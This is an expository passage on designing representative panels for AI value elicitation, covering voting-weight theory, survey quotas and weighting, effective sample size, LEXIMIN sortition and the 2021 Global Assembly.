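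The first factor shrinks with the square root of N, so the second has to grow with the square root of N to give everyone the same influence. India has about 158,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, so it should have about 400 times the voting power.

Voting power is different from voting weight. Suppose three invented countries, Large, Middle and Small, have 900, 90 and 10 million people. Weighting votes by the square root of population gives them 70%, 22% and 7% of the weight. Under a simple majority, Large decides everything alone. If a proposal needs three quarters of the weight, Large needs the support of either Middle or Small, so those two have equal power despite their unequal weights. With so few countries, no threshold makes power match weight.

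With more countries, one can come close. Słomczyński and Życzkowski designed the Jagiellonian Compromise, which combines square-root weights with a threshold chosen to match each country's voting power to its weight. That threshold was about 61.5% for the 27 EU members. For M countries of unknown sizes, they estimate the best threshold at 1/2 + 1/√(πM), or about 54% for 193 countries. A related formula that uses actual populations gives about 55.5%. Poland's government proposed the system at an EU summit in 2007, but the other leaders preferred the double majority.

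### When countries lean one way

Penrose assumed that people vote like independent coin tosses. If they did, the average margin between the two sides among N people would be √(2N/π). For India, that is about 31,000 people out of 1.48 billion, or 0.002% of the population. Real opinion on a contested subject is hardly ever so evenly divided.

*On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* (Grimmett, 2018) shows that a voter's chance of being decisive depends heavily on the national leaning assumed for each question, meaning the chance, shared by all voters in a country, of saying yes. If that leaning is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, a voter in a country of N voters is decisive with probability 1/N. With one million voters, that is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,250. If the leaning is always either one third or two thirds, the probability falls exponentially with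 population, and large countries would need extremely large weights to compensate.

Grimmett therefore considers another measure of influence, which is how much more often the yes side wins when a given person votes yes than when that person votes no. Multiplied by the population, this equals the average margin between the two sides. Penrose had also used this margin to justify the weights. If votes are independent, the margin grows with the square root of population. With either of the two national leanings, it grows in direct proportion to population, so a country's weight should too.

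Even if a slight leaning typically moves the share of yes votes only one percentage point from an even split, it outweighs the coin tosses in any country with more than about 2,500 voters, including Tuvalu.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that the assumption is unrealistic. They defend it as a neutral starting point for a constitution, since correlations vary by question and over time, and nobody has found an easy way to build them into a voting system. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016) make a good point in reply in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*. If voters really were interchangeable, nobody should mind redrawing the borders to make all constituencies equally large, which would remove the problem of weights. People do mind, presumably because they have more in common with their compatriots than with strangers across the border.

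Economists have reached similar results with a different goal. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) found that the weights that give everyone in a union the greatest total benefit depend on how strongly preferences are correlated within each country. A united country has much more to gain or lose overall from a decision than an evenly split one. Kurz and colleagues summarise the result as follows: weights should be proportional to the square root of population if people's preferences are independent, and to population itself if everyone in a country agrees. If people partly agree, the best weights can lie in between.

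Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013) give a separate reason for degressive weights in *Optimal Apportionment*. They assume that people value getting their way more when it seldom happens, so getting their way on 50% of decisions instead of 40% adds more to their satisfaction than going from 80% to 90%. Moving some weight from large countries to small ones can then raise total satisfaction, because the people who gain were losing more often. This argument applies directly to the worry that Small would be outvoted on every question that divides the countries.

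*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) studies choices along a scale, such as the level of a subsidy, instead of the yes-or-no decisions discussed so far. Each delegate takes the position of the country's median voter, the person with half the country on either side, and the assembly settles on the weighted median of the delegates. If people's positions are independent, the medians of large countries lie closer to the centre, because extreme views cancel out in a large population. Large countries are then decisive more often even without extra weight, and square-root weights are enough to equalise people's influence. If countries differ strongly from one another, their medians are spread out equally whatever their size, and weights should be roughly proportional to population. The 2016 paper found that in large populations even modest similarity among compatriots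 has this effect, although the country's power, and not strictly its weight, must be proportional to population.

### India, the United States and Tuvalu under each rule

The table shows the shares of the three countries if all 193 UN members take part, before rounding to whole seats. The last column compares the weight per resident in Tuvalu and India. For the square-root row, the total over all members comes from the 2017 populations in *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*.

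| Rule | India | United States | Tuvalu | Weight per person, Tuvalu to India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-state rule | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 158,000 to 1 |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 6.5% | 8.9% | 0.17% | 4,200 to 1 |
| One base seat each, 807 by population | 14.5% | 3.5% | 0.10% | 1,100 to 1 |
| Square root of population | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.01% | 400 to 1 |
| Population rule | 17.9% | 4.2% | 0.0001% | 1 to 1 |
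| Double majority, count of countries | 0.52% | 0.52% | 0.52% | 158,000 to 1 |
| Double majority, count of people | 17.9% | 4.2% | 0.0001% | 1 to 1 |

The compromises don't fall in a simple order from equal states to equal people. The square-root rule gives both India and Tuvalu less than Schwartzberg's formula or a base seat would, and medium-sized countries benefit. Chile, with 20 million people, would get about 0.54% under this rule, slightly more than under an equal-state rule and more than twice its share of the population.

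### Pooled training and votes on clauses

None of these works on voting weights deals with AI training, so applying them to it is an inference. The square-root law corrects for information lost in a two-stage count, where a national verdict leaves out the people who disagreed with it. A pooled count doesn't lose this information. If a country's raters split 17 to 16, all 33 judgments go into the total.

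Ordinary preference training works the same way. Each comparison adds its own term to the quantity that training minimises:

total error = sum over all comparisons of (rater's weight × error on that comparison)

A rater's term doesn't depend on whether other raters from the same country are evenly split. Equal influence therefore requires equal weight per person, so a country's total weight should be proportional to its population. Square-root weights would give people in Tuvalu 400 times the influence of people in India, with nothing to offset it. A developer may still want to favour small countries in a pooled count, for example because their people would otherwise almost never get their way. That reason comes from Koriyama and colleagues, and Penrose's mathematics doesn't support it.

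The law can apply when each country accepts or rejects a clause of a constitution. Suppose a developer asks every country's delegation whether a model should describe a religion as its followers would. Each delegation takes a vote and reports a single yes or no, and the developer combines the answers.

Penrose assumed that everyone in the country votes, though, whereas a panel seats only a few residents. If a country has N residents and n of them serve, a resident's chance of serving is n/N, and a member's chance of deciding the delegation's vote is about √(2/(πn)). Multiplying the two gives:

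chance that a given resident serves and decides the country's vote ≈ √(2n/π) / N

To make up for this, a country's voting power must be proportional to N/√n, where N is its population and n is the size of its delegation. If delegations grow in proportion to population, voting power is again proportional to the square root of population. If every country sends the same number of people, n is constant and voting power must be proportional to population itself, even when all votes are independent. Penrose's square-root weights would therefore be wrong for a panel in which a developer recruited 25 people from each country.

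National leanings are another reason to give large countries more than square-root weights. These leanings are probably strong on religion, family and sexuality and weaker on whether a model should use humour. A developer can check by comparing the margins within delegations over a series of trial votes. If large delegations split about as unevenly as small ones, their members' opinions don't behave like independent coin tosses, and square-root weights would give large countries too little power.

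Weights proportional to population bring back the problem in the Italian example. If a simple majority of the weight were enough, the seven largest countries could adopt a clause against the other 186. If each of the seven voted as a bare majority of its people wanted, the clause would need the support of only about 26% of the population of all UN members. Requiring a majority of countries as well would prevent that, but it would leave the developer's own rule in force more often.

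## How do stratified quotas and survey weights work?

The rules for dividing seats among countries don't specify who fills them. If India has 180 seats on a panel of 1,000, a developer could give all 180 to young graduates in Bengaluru. Organisers can guard against this with quotas, which control who gets a seat, and survey weights, which adjust how much each person's answers count after the survey.

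### Quotas on single attributes and on combinations

The simplest approach sets quotas for one attribute at a time. India's 180 seats might go to 90 women and 90 men, with 90 members under 35 and 90 aged 35 or over. A group of 90 young women and 90 older men meets all four quotas, yet it contains no older women and no young men. To rule this out, the organiser has to set a quota for each combination of sex and age, and the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added.

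| Attributes used | Separate quotas | Combinations | Average members per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 categories) | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Sex, age (4) | 6 | 8 | 22.5 |
| Sex, age, education (3) | 9 | 24 | 7.5 |
| Sex, age, education, region (6) | 15 | 144 | 1.25 |
| Sex, age, education, region, religion (4) | 19 | 576 | 0.3 |

If the quotas also include region, many combinations of categories are due less than one seat. This causes the same rounding problems within a single country that the population rule causes across countries.

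The same limit applies to much larger groups of raters. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, sorted 971 American raters by gender, age, race and education. Their categories allow 144 profiles, which leaves fewer than seven raters per profile on average, so they never used more than two attributes at once. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, used a dataset of 17,172 raters with 2,535 combinations of attributes, which again leaves about seven raters per combination.

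A workable compromise is to set a fixed quota for each combination of the two attributes that matter most, such as sex and age, and a separate quota range for every other attribute.

### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification corrects the balance of a sample after people have answered. CESSDA's *Weights of survey data* gives the example of a sample that is 66% men, drawn from a population that is 48% men. Each man gets a weight of 48/66, or 0.73, and each woman a weight of 52/34, or 1.53. The men's answers then make up 48% of the weighted total.

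The same division works for combinations of attributes if the organiser knows each combination's share of the population. Often the organiser knows only the separate totals, for example that half the population are women and 30% have a degree. Raking then adjusts the weights to match one attribute at a time, repeating until all of them fit.

Suppose 100 raters include 60 men and 40 women, and 60 of the 100 have a degree. The targets are 50 men, 50 women and 30 people with a degree.

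| Group | Raters | After matching sex | After matching education | After repeating | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 40 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 0.46 |
| Men without | 20 | 16.7 | 28.0 | 31.4 | 1.57 |
| Women with a degree | 20 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 0.57 |
| Women without | 20 | 25.0 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 1.93 |

Matching education moves the number of women off target, to 54.9 of the 100. A second round brings it to within about 0.1 of the target, and further rounds close the remaining gap.

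Raking matches the population total for each attribute but keeps the sample's relationship between attributes. In this sample, men are more likely than women to have a degree, so the weighted sample still has 18.6 male graduates and 11.4 female ones. If women hold most of the degrees in the population, the raked weights are wrong, and only population figures for each combination of gender and education would reveal the error. The European Social Survey therefore combines the two methods. Its weights match the population on each combination of age group, gender and education, but match region only as a separate total.

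### Recruiting one way and counting another

Weights are applied after recruitment, so a panel can recruit people by one rule and count them by another. The World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family and politics since 1981, is an example of this between countries. The survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024) reports that its seventh wave covered 66 countries and territories with 97,220 interviews, an average of about 1,470 each. Sample sizes differ far less between countries than populations do.

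Researchers then choose a weight. The population weight, as Zieliński (2015), in *Weighting data in cross-national perspective*, sets it out, is:

weight = country's population / number of people interviewed there

Zieliński insists on rescaling the weights so that they average 1. Otherwise, software that reads a weight as a number of people may treat a few thousand interviews as a sample of millions.

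Weights can also make every country count the same. The German social science archive GESIS (2022) defines such a weight for the European Values Study, the World Values Survey's sister project, as 1,000 divided by the number of interviews in the country. The World Values Survey has a variable with the same name.

The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogues population weights for individual countries. Its *World Values Survey* (2023) lists a weight of about 458,827 for each of 3,036 people interviewed in China. IHSN gives a weight of 18,730 for each of 1,000 people in Chile, and its *World Values Survey* (2024) gives 3,485 for each of 1,000 in Uruguay. With these weights, one Chinese respondent counts as much as about 132 Uruguayan respondents. The last column of the table uses an invented question to show how the choice of weights affects the result.

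| | China | Chile | Uruguay | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a statement (invented) | 60% | 40% | 30% | |
| Share of the result, unweighted | 60.3% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 50.1% |
| Share with equal-country weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Share with population weights | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 59.7% |

The same 5,036 interviews give a clear majority, a clear minority or a near tie, depending on how they are weighted. The unweighted row is the hardest to defend because it depends on how many interviews each national team happened to carry out, but a developer who pools ratings without thinking about weights will get that result.

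Survey organisations have no common default for weighting countries. AmericasBarometer (2025) typically gives each country's survey equal weight by scaling it to 1,500 people, which suits comparisons between countries.

The same separation works within a country. The organisers of the early World Values Survey in South Africa interviewed about as many white people as Black people, although white people were a small minority, and used weights to restore the proportions (described in IHSN's notes for the survey). They could then describe both groups in detail and still estimate national opinion. Similarly, a developer who wants to hear from deaf users can recruit 50 of them and then weight their answers to match their share of the population.

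### What heavy weights cost

Unequal weights make a panel less informative about the whole population than its size suggests. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If every judgment has the same variance σ², a plain average of n judgments has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight and Σ means adding up over everyone. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives (Σw)² / Σw², the size of the unweighted sample that would be just as precise.

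Suppose a developer recruits 100 raters from a country of 1.4 billion and 100 from a country of 10 million. Each rater in the first country stands for 14 million people and each in the second for 100,000, so the weights are 140 and 1:

(100 × 140 + 100 × 1)² / (100 × 140² + 100 × 1²) = 198,810,000 / 1,960,100 ≈ 101

The small country's raters, who make up half the total, add almost nothing to the combined estimate. Recruiting 900 more there would leave the figure at 101, while recruiting 900 more in the large country would raise it to about 1,014.

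The loss is greater for a worldwide panel. With population weights, the earlier panel of 965, with five raters from each UN member, has an effective sample size of only about 70. Ten people, five in India and five in China, would carry 35% of the weight. Even with random recruitment, an estimate of world opinion from this panel could be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 3 if seats had been allocated by population. A developer who wants a reliable world average therefore needs many more raters in the large countries.

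The formula measures precision only for the combined result. Weighting does not make the small country's own estimate, based on its 100 raters, any less precise. The European Social Survey (2023) asks each participating country to reach a minimum effective sample size so that national estimates are about equally precise whatever the population.

Weights within countries can be just as uneven. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (2021) lists weights from 0.04 to 17.97, so the heaviest respondent counted about 450 times as much as the lightest. Organisers often cap such weights so that one person's unusual answers don't sway the result, though this leaves the sample slightly unbalanced.

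### Neyman allocation

If a developer only wants the most precise estimate of average opinion across all countries, the best division of seats has a known formula, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

seats for a country = total seats × (N × S) / (sum of N × S over all countries)

N is the country's population and S is the standard deviation of judgments within it, a measure of how much people there disagree. Larger and more divided countries get more raters, while a country where everybody agrees would need only one.

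For a yes-or-no question, S is 0.5 if opinion is split evenly and 0.3 if it is split 90 to 10. Suppose people in Large (900 million) are split 90 to 10, while people in Middle (90 million) and Small (10 million) are split evenly. Of 100 seats, Large gets 84, Middle 14 and Small 2. Allocating seats by population alone would give them 90, 9 and 1. Disagreement shifts a few seats, but population largely determines the allocation, because S rarely differs between countries by more than a factor of two or three, while N can differ by a factor of 100,000.

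When opinion varies equally within every country, Neyman allocation is the same as the population rule. This gives the population rule a second justification, separate from the equal worth of persons, but it holds only if the goal is to estimate a world average. A developer also can't know S before surveying people, and S changes from question to question. A pilot could estimate it for a single topic, but population is the sensible default for a panel that will judge thousands of different prompts.

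An organiser who also wants to learn about Small can accept less precision. The table's figures apply when the level of disagreement is the same everywhere and the count is weighted by population.

| How 100 seats are divided | Large | Middle | Small | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 34 | 33 | 33 | 42 |
| By the square root of population | 71 | 22 | 7 | 85 |
| By population | 90 | 9 | 1 | 100 |

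Square-root recruitment gives Small seven raters instead of one but reduces the effective sample by 15%. Penrose's argument about voting power doesn't apply here, because the weights restore each country's share afterwards.

### When a voice is missing

Weights multiply the judgments people have given, so they can't represent a group if nobody from it took part. If only a few did, weighting makes them stand in for the whole group, whose views may differ from theirs. According to IHSN, early World Values Survey samples from China, India and Nigeria contained too few rural and illiterate people, and the organisers compensated by giving more weight to less-educated respondents. This works only to the extent that the less-educated people they reached, many of them in cities, thought like the villagers they missed.

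Weighting is less able to correct for underrepresentation in a live discussion. Suppose 160 deliberators sit at 20 tables of eight, and eight of them belong to a religious minority. Even if the organiser spreads them out, 12 tables have no member of that minority. Doubling the weight of the eight in the final vote changes the total, but the people at those 12 tables have already made up their minds without hearing how a proposed rule would affect a believer. It also doesn't add believers who might disagree with those eight. A lopsided panel of raters can still produce usable data, but a deliberating panel needs enough members of the minority in the room before it starts.

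Some researchers have tried to fill gaps with a language model told to answer as, say, an older Black woman with a degree. Xu and colleagues found that such answers matched human ones moderately well. But when Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, the models came closest to white, college-educated raters if given no profile. Adding a profile moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Simulated raters are therefore least reliable for the people a panel is most likely to be missing. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) found that five models generally matched human ratings best when given at most a few demographic attributes, and did worse with the full set.

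### How well do demographics predict judgments?

Quotas and weights rely on people in the same category making similar judgments. If they don't, a panel can match the census perfectly and still miss the range of opinion.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), an early test with broad coverage, pointed to real but modest differences between demographic groups. Pei and Jurgens collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, recruited to match the US population on sex, age and race. Some people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and others rated how polite emails were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens estimated the effect of each attribute on ratings of the same text.

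| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Black raters, compared with Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Hispanic raters, compared with Asian raters | −0.41 | +0.06 |
| Aged 60–64, compared with the youngest group | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 | −0.15 |

Pei and Jurgens concluded that who annotates the data matters, and several of these effects are too consistent to be chance. But their practical size can be small. On offensiveness, Black raters averaged 0.29 points above white raters. If a developer raised the Black share of a panel from 13% to 50% by replacing only white raters, the average rating would rise by about a tenth of a point.

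Pei and Jurgens also found that white raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with an older set of offensiveness scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black or Asian raters. They suspected that mostly white annotators had produced the older scores. Sample size probably explains part of the gap. Each comment had fewer than nine ratings, most of them presumably from white raters, and an average of one or two ratings is noisier than an average of six.

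In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help predict an individual's rating. They combined five datasets, including both of those above, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the rater's ID number.

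When the model had other ratings by the same person, demographics improved its predictions somewhat. The person's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number didn't improve them further. When the model had no other ratings by the person, demographics made almost no difference.

The researchers then found that demographics had helped because the model learned how particular people rate, though it learned very little about how groups rate. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, such as the only Asian man of a certain age with a graduate degree, because their profiles identified them individually. For people who shared a common profile, including it brought no consistent improvement.

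Xu and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They built a model with separate parts that can specialise in different demographic groups. It outperformed the other models for every group on the toxicity data, where raters disagreed a lot, but did worse on a chatbot safety dataset, where demographics were only weakly related to the ratings. However, the model also learned about individual raters, and between 40% and 92% of the raters in its tests had appeared in training, so these results don't separate group patterns from personal ones as cleanly as those of Orlikowski and colleagues.

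Judgments about advice are closer to what a value elicitation panel does. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 dilemmas with two possible actions and had ten people judge each dilemma. In one, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this fear to an equally frightened team, and 90% of raters preferred hiding it. Across the dilemmas about empathy, raters chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time, and the rate was the same for those from England, the United States and elsewhere. Apart from a few tiny groups, differences by age, gender and nationality were no more than about six percentage points on any of the four traits studied.

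These averages can conceal disagreement, because two groups could both choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different dilemmas. Nearly all 550 raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, a limitation that Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence therefore mostly covers quotas within rich, English-speaking countries. It can't show how far Nigerians and Norwegians would differ over a chatbot's answer about homosexuality or leaving a religion, subjects on which opinion surveys have long found wide gaps between countries. A quota for country may well capture much more disagreement than a quota for education. Testing this requires ratings of the same kind of material from many countries, which PRISM provides.

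Quotas also add little precision when demographics predict judgments weakly. If age, sex and education together account for 5% of the variation in judgments, a panel of 100 randomly chosen people matched to the population on all three is about as precise as 105 people chosen without quotas. Quotas help more when an attribute bears directly on the question. Orlikowski and colleagues note that differences between groups tend to be strongest in such cases, for example between LGBTQ and other raters of homophobic posts. A developer could therefore set different quotas for different topics instead of using one standard list.

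### Quotas on opinions

An organiser who cares most about values could recruit by values directly. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which people's stated values predicted their ratings better than demographic labels did. The organiser might ask applicants how important religion is in their lives and match the panel to a national survey that asked the same question. Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 citizens' panel, similarly set a quota for how concerned its members were about climate change, alongside quotas for age, education and other demographics.

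Demographic quotas have practical advantages over quotas based on opinion. A census supplies the targets, and outsiders can check the result. Applicants have less reason to lie than under an opinion quota, where people who learn that the panel needs more sceptics can claim to be sceptics. Demographic categories also bring in experience that opinion questions would miss, such as using a chatbot with a screen reader.

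Opinion quotas carry a further risk if they are too close to the question the panel will decide. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people want chatbots to defer to parents, and the organiser fills 70% of the seats with people who agree. The panel's first vote will only repeat the survey. If members change their minds during deliberation, the panel will no longer match its target, even though deliberation is partly meant to let them do so. Quotas for background attitudes, such as religiosity or trust in government, are safer because they widen the range of views without fixing the answer in advance.

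Choosing which attitudes to set quotas for also means deciding which disagreements should be represented on the panel. A developer that sets quotas for attitudes to technology but not for religion will get a panel balanced between enthusiasts and sceptics, but nearly all of them could be secular. A reasonable design would start with demographic quotas and add quotas for one or two background attitudes, chosen by someone other than the developer and published before recruitment starts.

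## What does selection by lottery add?

Quotas set how many graduates or religious believers sit on a panel, but not which ones. An organiser who picks the members can fill every quota with people likely to share the organiser's views. Sortition, or selection by lottery, removes that choice and gives each volunteer a chance of serving that outsiders can check. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a public question. Two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

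### From invitations to a panel

Organisers usually hold two lotteries. They first invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form the pool. They then draw the panel from the pool, subject to quotas. On average only 2% to 5% of those invited respond, so small differences in willingness to take part have large effects on who enters the pool.

Suppose 30% of a country's adults have a degree. An organiser invites 10,000 adults to fill 40 seats, and 6% of graduates accept but only 2% of everyone else do.

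| | Invited | In the pool | Expected seats without quotas | Seats with quotas | Pool member's chance with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3,000 | 180 | 22.5 | 12 | 6.7% |
| No degree | 7,000 | 140 | 17.5 | 28 | 20% |

The quotas restore the balance by giving volunteers without a degree three times the chance of selection that graduates have. Counted from the invitation, both groups have the same average chance, 0.4%. Individual chances still differ within each group, because someone who throws invitation letters away has no chance.

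Quotas also can't correct for a trait that nobody measured. If half the people in every category are keen on AI and accept the invitation three times as often as the rest, they will fill about three quarters of the seats.

Where organisers have no list of all residents, they may have to draw places first, then people within them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops algorithms for drawing the places and tests them on data from a German assembly on nutrition. If a city of one million has a 50% chance of being drawn, a town of 20,000 has a 1% chance, and organisers send 500 letters to each place drawn, every resident of either has the same 1 in 4,000 chance of getting a letter.

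### Six volunteers, three seats

Quotas on several attributes at once make the second lottery harder. Flanigan and colleagues designed a method called LEXIMIN that makes the lowest selection chance of any pool member as high as the quotas allow. It then maximizes the second-lowest chance without reducing the lowest, and continues in the same way with the third-lowest and so on.

A pool of six can be worked by hand. Ana and Bea are women with degrees, and Carl is a man with one. Dina and Eva are women without degrees, and Finn is a man without one. The panel needs two women and one man, of whom one has a degree and two don't. Only five panels fit:

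- Ana, Dina and Finn
- Ana, Eva and Finn
- Bea, Dina and Finn
- Bea, Eva and Finn
- Carl, Dina and Eva

| Lottery | Ana | Bea | Carl | Dina | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for each panel | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Lowest chance raised, nothing else | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| LEXIMIN | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Drawing one of the five panels at random gives Carl a 20% chance, because he fits on only one of them. Ana, Bea and Carl are competing for one seat, so no lottery can give all three more than a one-in-three chance. Choosing Carl's panel a third of the time gives each of them that chance.

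This first step leaves open how to treat Dina and Eva. An organiser could always seat Dina beside Ana or Bea, which would guarantee Dina a place and leave Eva with a one-third chance. The lowest chance would still be a third, so LEXIMIN then raises the next-lowest. Dina, Eva and Finn share two seats, so the best it can do is give each a two-thirds chance. The organiser can then choose the panel by rolling one die. A one or a two selects Carl's panel, and each other number selects a different one of the remaining four.

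Real pools allow far too many panels to list, so the software starts with a few valid panels, computes the fairest lottery among them, and searches for the panel that would improve fairness most if added. It repeats this until no other panel would help. Flanigan and colleagues proved that a fairest lottery always exists over a fairly small set of panels, and in practice the search ends after few rounds.

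### Ten real pools

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used before. The older method filled seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. The researchers tested both on ten pools from six organisations in Europe and North America. These are four of them:

| Pool | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
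|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten pools, the older method gave somebody almost no chance of being selected. Chances were still unequal under LEXIMIN, but the lowest was between 26% and 65% of the average. In the median pool, 46% of members had a lower chance under the older method than anybody had under LEXIMIN, so LEXIMIN improved their chances.

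The people the older method rarely chose tended to have several traits common among volunteers. People with these traits join pools more often, but a rough calculation by Flanigan and colleagues suggests that this could not make up for the lowest chances of selection. In the median pool, the unluckiest member had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To compensate, that person would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is already 2% to 5%.

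The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines picked the three digits, and each volunteer could look up how many of the panels included them.

LEXIMIN's main weakness is that it can reward lying. If Carl hides his degree, his chance of selection rises from a third to a half, because the fairest lottery then gives everyone the same chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes an earlier finding that volunteers can even guarantee themselves a seat by misreporting their traits. LEXIMIN allows this because it raises low chances without regard to how high the others become. The risk is greatest with quotas on attitudes, which organisers can't verify.

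### Rounding country seats at random

A lottery can also divide seats among countries. Ash, Birch and Cedar, the invented countries used earlier to compare rounding methods, had exact shares of 5.24, 3.36 and 0.40 of nine seats. After each gets the whole part of its share, one seat remains. The organiser can put 100 tickets in a hat, 24 for Ash, 36 for Birch and 40 for Cedar, and draw one. Ash's average over many draws is then:

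5 × 0.76 + 6 × 0.24 = 5.24

The other two countries also receive exactly their shares on average. The three possible outcomes are the ones that D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainders produce, but the outcome is drawn by lottery rather than chosen by the organiser.

When several seats are left over, the organiser can lay the exact shares end to end on a line. Ash occupies 0 to 5.24, Birch 5.24 to 8.60 and Cedar 8.60 to 9. The organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.70, and marks 0.70, 1.70 and so on up to 8.70. Each country gets one seat for each mark in its stretch, so Ash gets 5, Birch 3 and Cedar 1. Every country gets its share rounded down or up, and its average over many draws equals its exact share. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia designed a more elaborate lottery that also prevents a country from losing a seat when the panel grows.

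With a lottery, India would get 18 of the 100 seats on a world panel about 89% of the time and 17 otherwise. Tuvalu would get a seat about once in 8,800 panels. Small countries as a group would average exactly the seats their population is due, whereas they fall far short under Sainte-Laguë.

Lottery rounding gives each country its exact share of seats only on average, which helps a country little if the panel meets only once. Even with repeated draws, a country due 0.4 seats per panel has an 8% chance of missing five panels in a row. Lottery rounding therefore suits a developer that renews its panel often or carries missed fractions of a seat forward.

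### A hundred points on the map

In 2021 civil-society organisations ran the first citizens' assembly for the whole world, the Global Assembly, around that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. Its 100 members spent 68 hours online discussing how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis. Mellier and Wilson (2023), in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, give the organisers' account of recruitment. A computer picked 100 points on the world map at random, using NASA data to favour densely populated areas. Near each point, a local organisation called a community host looked for candidates by knocking on doors and approaching people in the street. The organisers then selected members from them to match the world's population on age, gender, education and views on climate change.

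Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) report in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, their evaluation of the project, that the points fell in 49 countries and territories. China and India had 18 each and the United States had five, close to what a population rule would give. Japan and Mexico had none, though each has about 1.6% of the world's people. If an organiser draws 100 points independently, a country of that size has about a 20% chance of getting none. Marking off exact shares on a line would have guaranteed both countries a seat.

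The members matched most of the targets closely. The age targets refer to people aged 15 and over.

| | World target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never attended school or left before age 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Consider climate change a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |

The Global Assembly's 100 members were a much broader group than any panel of raters that AI developers have documented. About a third had little or no schooling, and hosts interpreted for those who didn't speak English. Only two members dropped out, according to the assembly's facilitation guide.

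The figures don't show how people got into the pool of 675 candidates. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but several hosts recruited friends, colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. Curato and colleagues found practical reasons for this. Pandemic lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and hosts in authoritarian countries had difficulty approaching strangers about a political event. A host in a Latin American city thought recruiting in the street was too dangerous.

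Recruiting through friends favours people with ties to civil-society groups, and a lottery among those candidates can't undo that bias. Curato and colleagues also suggest, more sympathetically, that in a close-knit community the host may know everyone, so an impersonal lottery may be impossible. That defence is good for a village but weak for a large city. The personal tie also continued after selection, because hosts often sat with members and translated for them. A developer could have one organisation recruit and another translate, and publish how each candidate knew the recruiter.

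### Varied people, similar arguments

Curato and colleagues compared what members said in small groups with the positions common in global debates about climate change. They found that most members wanted faster and fairer action within existing political and economic systems. They found no climate denial, no deep criticism of capitalism, and only limited discussion of how to adapt to a warmer world. A critic of lotteries could conclude that an organiser who wants a range of arguments should recruit people for their arguments.

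But the choice of members probably wasn't the main cause. When hosts recruited them, 32% of members said climate change was not a global crisis. The evaluators suspect that some of them didn't know enough to give a meaningful answer, but the panel didn't lack people outside the consensus.

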